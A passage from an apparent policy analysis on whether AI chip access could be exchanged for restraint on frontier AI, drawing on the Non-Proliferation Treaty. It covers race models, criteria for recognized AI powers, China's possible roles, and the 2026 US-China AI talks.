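A leader can share chips in instalments, as it can knowledge, so it always has another delivery to withhold. But a follower can use chips to find out things nobody knows yet, whereas old discoveries mostly give it knowledge the leader already has. Sharing chips therefore leaves the leader with less control over the gap between them than sharing knowledge does.

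In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had paused. Catching up takes so long because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for at Gan's baseline cost. At half that cost an agreement could start, but it would fail within a year.

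Gan's inputs are illustrative, and both sides pause in the model, so it fits the MIRI agreement better than an agreement with a recognized power. The comparison is still relevant to a chip exchange, because every large delivery moves the follower from the first situation towards the second.

In Gan's model, compute also keeps growing during the pause, so the twelve months shrink to less than six after two years even if neither side cheats. In the main example, monitoring stops being worthwhile after about nineteen months. Verified safety research by both countries would make the pause more valuable and could keep monitoring worthwhile for about twenty-five months.

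A supplier could try to keep the follower's strength within bounds by limiting deliveries. Suppose each year's chips add 0.5 to the dependent follower's race payoff of 4, and a tenth of the accumulated gain is lost each year as chips fail or become outdated. The race payoff would level off at 9, just below the point at which the follower leaves. If each year's chips added 0.6, the payoff would rise towards 10 and pass the follower's exit point after about twenty-one years, and the deal may collapse much sooner if both sides can foresee this. If deliveries are too small, the follower stays weak and the leader has little reason to continue.

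A follower that is sent no chips will not stay weak indefinitely, because smuggling, domestic chips and better algorithms all raise its payoff from racing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a strong, cheap model despite the controls by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. The Cipher Brief accepts that American controls gained time, and describes the later conditional sales to China as an attempt to keep some leverage. In the game, such sales make sense only while they slow the follower's own chip industry more than they add to its capacity to race.

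Selling chips also lacks a safety benefit that sharing knowledge has in Stafford and Trager's model. The leader shares only discoveries it has already tried, so the follower avoids repeating the leader's accidents. A buyer of chips runs its own experiments and can make its own mistakes. But selling chips is commercially easier for a leader than sharing knowledge, which gives up an exclusive advantage. The revenue from chip sales raises the leader's payoff under the deal, but also makes it less willing to cut off a customer that cheats.

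### Two players, a known gap and one finish line

Both games have two players, but a chip agreement would involve several suppliers and many buyers. The United States alone could not punish a follower if Taiwan, the Netherlands or Japan kept selling to it. A leader might also gain little from one follower's restraint if another continued to race, and would offer less for it. Stafford and Trager defend the simplification by treating the nuclear treaty as a bargain between two groups of states, but this works only as long as the members of each group act together.

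Their model also assumes that states know exactly how far apart they are. If the true gap in the example is 2 but the leader believes it is 3, the leader refuses to share, although both sides would gain from a deal. If the follower believes the gap is 1, the follower refuses instead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption and lets states be unsure of each other's capabilities. The 2024 journal version notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed and too little in safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. Better information could therefore calm a race but still end an exchange, if it showed the leader that it had less to fear than it thought.

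In the model, transformative AI arrives in one step and the players have no further moves, so the leader owes nothing once it has won. This assumption matters most to the follower, which accepts the deal because it would probably have lost anyway and at least receives knowledge along the way. A real government might refuse chips on those terms unless the leader also promised something about how it would use its victory, but once the leader had won, the follower would have no threat left to enforce that promise. If AI's advantages build up gradually instead, the leader never reaches a point where it can safely stop sharing, but it must keep judging, year after year, that its rival is still worth restraining.

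## What makes a state a recognized weapon state

A treaty needs a rule for classing every government as either a recognized weapon state or a restrained state, and the restrained governments must be willing to sign a treaty with that rule. Models of a race don't need such a rule because they start with one state ahead and another behind.

### A bomb exploded before 1967

The third paragraph of Article IX, in the text UNODA publishes, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

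A state must have both manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon to qualify. This excluded countries that merely hosted an ally's bombs and countries that had built a bomb in secret without exploding one, such as Israel, whose secret bomb Robichaud dates to 1967 in Asterisk. An explosion was also public evidence that a country had the bomb, because other governments could detect it with their own instruments.

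Weapon-state status went to the government that made and detonated the bomb, regardless of where the test took place. France held its first test in the Algerian desert and Britain held its first off the coast of Australia, yet Algeria and Australia are both non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's status, while Kazakhstan, which contained the main Soviet test site, joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

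A factual test also let the drafters avoid a diplomatic problem by covering Beijing without naming it. In 1968 the United States did not recognize the government in Beijing, and Taiwan's government held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. A list of the Security Council's permanent members would have given weapon-state status to Taipei, which had no bomb.

### What the status gives and withholds

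A nuclear-weapon state may keep its weapons and need not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. It can also veto amendments, because Article VIII requires a majority of the parties to approve them, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board. An approved amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

The treaty does not say that these states may keep their weapons forever. Its preamble names "the liquidation of all their existing stockpiles" as a goal, and Article VI obliges every party to negotiate on disarmament. *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks the nuclear-weapon states to promise explicitly that they will not seek permanent possession, which suggests that Beijing does not think Article VI settles the point. China wants the countries with the largest arsenals to reduce first,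 and *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026), from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accuses China of refusing disarmament talks.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state only by what it did before 1967. A nuclear-weapon state that scrapped its last warhead would therefore still meet the definition, and no other state can meet it now, whatever it does.

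### China's long way in

China presented its first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, as an attack on this kind of division. Its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the previous year's partial ban on nuclear tests a fraud that protected the monopoly of three powers. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," it said of the United States and its partners. China said it aimed to break the monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It promised never to use them first and proposed a summit of all countries to discuss banning them.

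The treaty offered China the status of a recognized weapon state, but China denounced it. Ten days before governments began signing, Peking Review (1968) carried a People's Daily commentary titled "Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union". In the 1970s China still regarded the treaty as a conspiracy by the two superpowers to keep other countries from getting the bomb, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (2019), from the state broadcaster CGTN.

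China took on commitments to the IAEA in stages. It joined the agency in 1984, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The following year it offered to put some of its civilian facilities under safeguards, according to its national report in the Federation of American Scientists' *1995 Review and Extension Conference*. In November 1991 it promised to notify the agency of its larger shipments of nuclear material to and from non-nuclear-weapon states.

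By then China had decided to join. Premier Li Peng announced the decision "in principle" in August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister. He said the purpose was to promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. France had announced earlier that year that it intended to sign, so China risked being the only one of the five outside the treaty. Zhan's *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (2022) connects the change with China's rising international status after the Cold War, when arms control became a way of dealing with the other major powers.

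China joined the treaty on 9 March 1992. France, the last of the five recognized weapon states to join, followed on 3 August, according to the US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). Despite nearly a quarter of a century of hostility to the treaty, China joined as a recognized weapon state, because Article IX lets any state join at any time and China's 1964 test still qualified it for that status.

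When China joined the treaty, it became bound by the export rules but gave up no weapons. Its accession shows that a great power may come to accept unequal rules that favour it, but it is poor evidence that an offer of technology would persuade a great power to forgo nuclear weapons in return.

### India's way around

India tested its first device in 1974, more than seven years after the treaty's cutoff. It called the explosion peaceful, but that would have made no difference under Article IX, which counts any nuclear explosive device. India could have joined only by giving up the bomb, unless the parties amended the treaty. It had long objected to dividing states by a date, and it stayed out and tested again in 1998.

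India, which was outside the treaty, was subject to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule. The rule barred most nuclear sales to any country, other than the five recognized weapon states, that did not accept safeguards on all its facilities. Goodman notes that the group's guidelines go beyond what the treaty requires.

On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from this rule. India had pledged to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing. Its plan placed 14 of 22 power reactors under inspection. In 2015 Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, agreed to sell India uranium again.

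India thus obtained much of the trade that the treaty's members enjoy without promising to give up nuclear weapons. The treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states stayed closed to India, but the suppliers changed their own rules because the United States wanted India as a partner and several exporters wanted it as a customer. The group decides by consensus, so China, a member since 2004, could have blocked the exemption but did not. In its 2026 working paper, China still calls on states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states, which in India's case would mean disarming.

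A chip agreement with a closed list would face similar pressure. An excluded state with a large market and powerful friends could refuse to join, continue its frontier projects and wait for suppliers to make an exception. If they did, every restrained party would see that another state had obtained the chips without accepting the restraint.

### What could replace the explosion

No event in AI has yet sorted states as clearly as a nuclear test does. Robichaud compares AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when researchers saw a potential for harm but nobody knew what form it would take. If AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, as AI Frontiers argues, someone would have to choose the threshold for recognizing a state as an AI power.

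Only an agreement with two classes of states, such as NPT+, needs a test for which states belong in the recognized class. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the United States and China as countries whose AI infrastructure NPT+ would leave largely alone, but other governments would want to know how they could qualify.

The simplest test to write would be a training run above a certain size. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi reported training Falcon 180B, its 2023 model, on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight for each token, that comes to:

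6 × 180 billion weights × 3.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Emirati model therefore took more training compute than DeepSeek's, although the Chinese model was much more capable. Both countries would qualify under a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a cut-off at the end of 2024, the United States would qualify through GPT-4. France probably would too, because Epoch AI estimated that a 2024 model from the French company Mistral had passed that level. China's DeepSeek-V3 would fall short by a factor of three. China might still qualify through a larger model from another company, but Chinese developers often do not publish the figures needed to check. Negotiators would almost certainly reject a rule that recognized France but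 left China's status in doubt.

### Ability, and a lag of months

A test of what a model can do would be closer to the treaty's "exploded" criterion, because an explosion showed that the bomb worked. A state might qualify once one of its developers had a model that could, say, break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The rule would also need an equivalent of "manufactured". Otherwise a Gulf state could download an open-weight model from China, adapt it, pass the test and claim the status without having built a model itself.

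Whether China qualified would depend on how far it trailed the United States. Epoch AI puts open-weight models about four months behind the best models of any kind. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks alone. If the rule recognized any state within six months of the leader, China would qualify on Epoch AI's figure but might not on the institute's.

Neither figure measures the distance between two countries very well. Epoch AI's figure compares ways of releasing a model, and it is a rough guide to China because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. It can overstate China's lag if Chinese companies have stronger unpublished models. It can understate the lag if American companies are using better systems internally, or if followers have tuned their models to well-known tests. The institute's figure covers one kind of skill,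 and the results of cyber evaluations depend on the tools and compute that testers give each model. A four-month average could also hide a much longer lag in some ability that mattered more to the agreement.

With lags this short, moving the cut-off date by a few months could change which states are recognized. Suppose that an American developer first reached the required ability on 1 January. China would follow in early May if it were four months behind and in early August if it were seven. A cut-off on 1 April would recognize only the United States, one in June would include China only if the four-month estimate was right, and one at the end of the year would recognize both countries. The nuclear treaty's drafters had far more room in choosing a date, because nineteen years separated the first American test from the first Chinese one, and another 26 months passed before the cut-off.

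### Chips, or a list of names

Counting chips would be easier than testing models. If the threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents, the United States would easily qualify. China would too if chips in Hong Kong counted, since about 600,000 H200s were there in November 2026 and an H200 is about as fast as an H100. If only chips on the mainland counted, the answer would depend on estimates of Chinese-made and smuggled chips. It is also unclear whether to count the capacity that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

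The Gulf states would be near the line. In November 2025 the United States authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each allowance comes to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, and one more licence could put either country over the line.

A stock of chips would be a particularly bad test of who counts as a recognized power in such an exchange. Suppliers would reward restraint with chips, and a party that bought enough of them would become a recognized power and be released from the restraint. The United States could also decide who became a recognized power through its export licences. Nuclear suppliers never had that problem, because importing reactors, in any quantity, did not make a country a nuclear-weapon state.

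Governments could list the recognized states by name instead of setting a test. A list of the five permanent members of the Security Council would include Britain, France and Russia for reasons that have little to do with AI, and would leave out the Gulf states however many chips they owned. Using a list would be an openly political choice, but the only reason for excluding a state would be that others were already powerful.

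| Possible test | United States | China | United Kingdom | France | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | If Google DeepMind counts as British | Yes | The UAE, with Falcon 180B |
| Training run above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024 | Yes | Uncertain; DeepSeek-V3 falls short | If Google DeepMind counts as British | Probably | No known run |
| Own model within six months of the leader | Yes | On some estimates | If Google DeepMind counts as British | Probably not | Probably not |
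| 100,000 H100-equivalents in the country | Yes | Yes if Hong Kong counts | Uncertain | Uncertain | Close, if licensed chips arrive |
| Permanent seat on the Security Council | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

France's entry in the third row is based partly on a 2024 assessment by Emery-Xu and colleagues that European AI was a distant third behind American and Chinese AI, with few signs of catching up.

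### When the developer is a company

It was clear which state had exploded a bomb, but it can be less clear which state a frontier AI system belongs to, because the company that builds it can have its headquarters, owners, engineers and chips in different countries.

Britain would count as a leading AI power if laboratories were classified by location, but as a minor one if they were classified by ownership. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent. In a footnote, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that almost all the major AI firms are American, Chinese or British, but the most common list of nine contains only American and Chinese ones. Falcon 180B is also hard to place, because an Emirati government institute developed it but trained it on chips rented from Amazon.

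The nuclear precedent favours the state that made the weapon over the state where it was tested. Algeria and Australia did not become recognized weapon states when France and Britain tested bombs there. American export rules already use a company's headquarters as a criterion, and a compute agreement could attribute a model to the state where the developer's ultimate parent company is based. This would be workable, but a takeover could then move a country's claim to recognized status abroad. If an American company bought Mistral, France might lose its only qualifying developer.

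Recognition would also affect where companies locate. If only the United States and China could permit frontier training, an ambitious French or Emirati developer would have a strong reason to move to one of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Mistral has already lobbied European regulators to relax their rules, arguing that the rules could hinder European firms trying to catch up. A ban at home would be a much stronger reason to leave than a regulation. The recognized powers would gain talent and investment from the states that had agreed to restraint, so those states would give up more than it appeared when they signed.

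A company's achievement in AI also may not give its government a capability that the government controls. Nuclear-weapon states controlled their bombs, but a government might be recognized because of a model it could not use without the developer's consent. A rival might still treat that model as part of the government's military strength.

### The rush to qualify

If governments announced a cut-off date in advance, every state that could afford to qualify would have a reason to do so in time. Suppose the test was a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and states had a year to complete one. At 40 per cent utilisation, this would take about 7,900 H100s. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, the chips would cost about $250 million.

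That is cheap for a permanent exemption. At the repeated game's discount factor of 0.9, the status would need to be worth $25 million a year to cover the cost of the chips. The model would not have to be good, since a developer could pass a test based on FLOP by training on worthless data. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would raise the price to $2.5 billion, which Britain, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could still afford.

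A test of ability would be harder to pass with a useless model, but it would make the rush to qualify more dangerous. A government would have to sponsor a system with the abilities that the agreement was meant to contain, and the deadline would leave developers little time for safety work. Several governments that had no plans for such a system might start building one to keep the option of recognized status.

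The nuclear drafters avoided giving states a reason to rush to test by choosing a cut-off date that had already passed. The date was eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no new test could make a country a recognized weapon state. India could extract plutonium by the mid-1960s, and a 1970 deadline might have led it to conduct its first test earlier.

Governments could also set a past cutoff date for AI, but they would have trouble establishing which training runs had taken place before it. Other countries detected the nuclear explosions at the time. The evidence for training runs would be records held by the developers, who would now have a reason to exaggerate what they had done. Negotiators would also know roughly which countries each date would admit, so in arguing about the date they would be arguing about which countries to admit.

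A cut-off date in the past would not stop an excluded state from reaching the same ability later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a state that missed the cut-off could match a qualifying run two years later with a ninth of the compute. Like India, it would have the technology without the status, but it would have got there much sooner and more cheaply.

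## Whether China would be restrained or recognized

Negotiators would judge any test for recognized powers mainly by whether China passed it. China's AI industry comes closest to matching America's, and China is the main target of the chip controls that suppliers could relax in exchange for restraint. As a restrained party, China would receive chips and stop short of the frontier, while as a recognized power it would keep building frontier systems and help the United States restrain everyone else. The two countries could instead accept the same limits, or the agreement could leave China out.

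### What Beijing has asked for

China was using the language of Article IV at the United Nations before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security*, by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution, which is not binding, concerns technology with both civilian and military uses. The Assembly urged governments to promote trade in such technology for peaceful purposes and to drop restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. It also objected to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against the resolution.

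The resolution leaves existing non-proliferation obligations intact. This condition matters for nuclear technology, because the NPT requires buyers to accept safeguards. No treaty imposes anything similar on buyers of AI chips, so for chips the resolution amounts to a claim to access without restraint.

Xi Jinping made a similar claim for AI in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also supports human control of AI, testing systems according to their risk, and discussing an international AI institution within the UN.

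In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan in Shanghai that called for more data centres and computing power, help for developing countries, and joint work on safety. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. China would then help organize access to AI rather than apply for it as a customer.

Beijing has kept to these positions. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman again called for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China also argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports.

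Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 action plan limits how capable a Chinese system may become, or divides countries into those that may build the most advanced AI and those that may not. Both are partly meant to appeal to developing countries, and China's own curbs on mineral exports fit poorly with the 2021 resolution. Still, China has promised equal rights to everyone, so it would find it embarrassing to sign a two-class agreement, whichever class it joined.

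### China as a restrained party

Giving China access to chips in exchange for restraint would be the arrangement closest to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument for it has three premises: China needs foreign chips, it could tolerate giving up frontier development, and it would accept a lower status than the United States.

The first premise is fairly strong. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms have in 2026. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, ran policy on AI and China at the White House under President Biden. By that estimate, legal imports equal to a tenth of the American total would raise China's new computing power to six times what its own factories supply.

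The second premise also has some support. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts its ability to control frontier models, it may focus on putting good-enough AI into factories and military equipment. A government with those priorities would give up less by stopping short of the frontier.

One objection is that Beijing is favouring domestic chips over the H200 to end the dependence that makes the exchange possible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in this effort, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the dependence might last long enough for a short agreement.

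But Washington has not offered anything better than the H200. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump suggested China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. A country giving up frontier AI would probably expect something better in return.

The third premise is the weakest, for reasons of security as well as pride. West Germany and Japan stayed non-nuclear under American protection. China would give up frontier AI while its main military rival kept it, and no third country could protect it. The United States could promise not to use its advantage against China, but Beijing would have no way to enforce the promise.

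Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Supplying China with more chips would not remove that suspicion, because the United States could stop supplying them.

### China as a recognized power

The precedent for recognizing China is the joint sponsorship of the NPT by the United States and the Soviet Union. They first had to resolve a dispute over an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with NATO allies, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. Washington dropped the plan. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee, leaving the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

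The United States and the Soviet Union continued to cooperate after the treaty took effect. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's part of the Kalahari desert. The Soviets told the Americans, and South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from both countries and other governments.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the regime by this shared interest in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the superpowers colluded to keep the bomb from others, which differs from the usual picture of a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The logic of collusion can be set out in four steps:

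1. Each superpower loses influence when another country gets the bomb, even if that country is an ally.
2. Neither can easily prevent this alone, because a country under pressure from one may turn to the other.
3. If each restrains its own allies and refuses to help the other's, most countries find a bomb too costly to pursue.
4. A treaty with inspections helps each superpower see whether the other is doing its part.

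If this is right, reactors and fuel were inducements that made the policy easier to enforce. This explanation fits the pressure that each superpower put on its own allies. It fits less well for countries that wanted the treaty because it restrained their neighbours. Superpower pressure and the wish to restrain neighbours probably both played a part.

The same logic could apply to AI. The United States has the most control over the chips, while Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so neither country alone could keep advanced AI from the rest of the world. Both governments also fear terrorists and criminals. In May 2026, Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would work on keeping models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

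Each government has also begun to restrict its own companies. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back* that the United States uses export controls to decide who may use the strongest models, and that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. These restrictions resemble the ban on transfers in Article I of the NPT, but each government is acting partly out of fear that the other will use its models for cyberattacks.

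The United States could recognize China's right to build frontier AI while still restricting its access to chips, odd as it seems to grant a right and deny the means. A similar combination existed during the Cold War. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the NPT even though the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the treaty's negotiation, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls.

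The parallel with the Soviet Union is imperfect because the Soviets did not need American parts for their bombs, while Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips. China might therefore demand looser controls in return for its help. McGuire would refuse, on the grounds that the superpowers never assisted each other's weapons programmes.

Recognizing China would also do nothing to limit its race with the United States, and neither would NPT+. The Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 10,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in 1986, while the Soviet Union was helping to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

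Chinese companies would also lose some commercial influence if they stopped releasing their best models openly. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models have more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Closing the best models would also undermine Beijing's talk of equal rights, but that might not be decisive, since China joined the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state after decades of denouncing the treaty for dividing states into two classes.

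### China as an equal under mutual limits

Under mutual limits, China and the United States would each restrain themselves because the other did, and neither would receive technology in return. The precedents are the Soviet–American arms control agreements rather than Article IV. Among the AI proposals, the MIRI agreement comes closest to this arrangement because it would place both countries under the same compute thresholds.

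Equal treatment suits China's official position better than the other arrangements, but "equal" can mean several things when one side is ahead. McGuire puts the Chinese lag at eight months. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows roughly threefold in eight months. The table shows how different rules would change that lag, assuming it comes only from compute and that China can get the chips each rule allows.

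| Rule for both countries | Effect on the United States | Effect on China | China's lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling at today's American level | Stops growing | Can grow threefold | None, after eight months |
| A freeze at each country's present level | Stops growing | Stops growing | Permanent |
| The largest run may only double each year | Slows down | Slows down | 19 months |
| A ceiling below both countries' present level | Must make smaller runs | Must make smaller runs | None in new training runs |

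The third rule would more than double China's lag in time, even though it looks even-handed, because a threefold gap takes longer to close at a slower pace. Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal on pacing AI development that leaves it permanently second. He may well be right, which would rule out the freeze and make it hard to persuade China to accept the slowdown. A ceiling at today's American level would require the United States to give up its lead. A lower ceiling would treat both countries' new training runs equally, but it would restrict both countries the most, and they would still have to agree on what to do with the stronger American models that already exist.

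The historical evidence on deals between unequal rivals is mixed. Faran Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, claims that every bilateral strategic arms agreement either followed overall parity or came when one side had concluded that it could not win. The five-party Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial exception. It limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. In return, both promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan accepted these terms but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Unequal limits can hold for a time, but the disadvantaged country may stop accepting them as it grows stronger.

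China has avoided limits of this kind on nuclear weapons. It refused to discuss its growing arsenal before the May 2026 summit, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). McGuire adds that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. He also thinks China has not experienced a near-disaster like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of that crisis.

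A simpler explanation is that China has the smaller arsenal and sees no reason to lock in its inferiority by treaty. If so, China could become more open to AI limits as it caught up, although the United States would probably become less open to them.

Among American critics, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that Beijing favours international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while McGuire observes instead that China is reluctant to sign at all. Both warn against trusting an unverified promise, but neither shows that China would cheat under effective inspection.

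The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while rivals in AI compete over chips, energy and talent. Mutual limits could still cap data centres and training runs, which inspectors can count to some extent. The objection is stronger against limits on talent or ideas.

### Leaving China out

Belfield thinks an International AI Agency without China is more likely than one with it. He cites general antagonism between the US and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. His proposed partnership for frontier training would exclude China particularly because of the espionage fears, since members would be handling technology worth stealing.

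Excluding China would also make the rest of the agreement easier to run. The countries that make advanced chips already cooperate on export controls against China, so they could offer access to the other members without negotiating with Beijing. Belfield recognizes that if every country developing frontier AI belonged to the same body, none could undercut the others on safety, and that leaving out China would give up this advantage.

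The size of that drawback depends on how much exclusion holds China back. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China will develop advanced AI in any case, even if it remains behind. An excluded China could also supply others. The US State Department concluded in a 1983 assessment, since declassified, that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme while outside the NPT. A Chinese AI company could similarly supply others by publishing a model's weights.

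Belfield proposes that the allied partnership keep some contact with outsiders. It could share redacted risk assessments and let them inspect its data centres, to show that it was not hiding a dangerous project. He suggests that verification between rivals could eventually become a separate agreement, "a new START for AI", named after the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Excluding China could thus lead to mutual limits, but Chinese officials would have to accept reassurance from a group formed partly to keep China behind.

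### The talks of 2026

The first official U.S.-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage. Sources who attended told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. The named witnesses are all American, and Chinese officials could reasonably reply that chips were the AI issue they most needed to discuss.

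Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts had prepared the way through several years of informal meetings, according to a retired American general in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). The subject then largely lapsed. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that they did not discuss it in depth.

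Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into protected computer systems, renewed both governments' interest in the spring of 2026. Before meeting Xi in Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. At the meeting, they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next exchange by November.

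The agreement limits neither country's AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that it has no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of power. She calls such steps confidence-building measures, voluntary ways for rivals to reduce misunderstandings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the incident channel could work, both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share.

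On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any major military operation that used AI. The published Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

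The leaders still disagreed about wider rules. In a speech at the same summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that might control or stifle AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The new American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would also discuss tariffs. Neither government had by then announced any result that offered chips in return for restraint.

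### The claim about a two-year lead

According to a headline on Mahmood's column in Pakistan's Express Tribune of 2 November 2026, Washington "now wants a two-year lead before talking to Beijing". Mahmood attributes this view to unnamed "US policymakers" and puts the present American lead at six to twelve months.

The figure closely matches McGuire's proposal from before the May summit. He wanted the United States to tighten export controls until its lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and then negotiate. He expected a weaker China to accept limits more readily and to fear being caught cheating. On 24 September, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he called a deal "extremely unlikely today". McGuire had left the government by then, so the two-year target is an outside expert's advice, and there is little basis for calling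 it American policy.

In May, however, Bessent said Washington could hold talks because it was already "in the lead". He did not ask for a larger lead first, and the talks began. Washington later tightened the controls on rented chips, as McGuire wanted, but officials did not present this as a step towards a negotiation.

The proposal would also take time. Even if Chinese developers stopped making progress, an American lead of eight months would take sixteen more months to reach two years. If they advanced at half the American pace, it would take thirty-two months, so counting from May 2026, negotiations would begin in January 2029. By then the United States might have built the systems that an agreement was meant to prevent.

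McGuire's plan could also make Washington less willing to bargain. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that a leader two years ahead would offer less for its rival's restraint. McGuire expects China to seek limits on American AI at that point, but he does not explain why the United States would grant them.

### Which place fits

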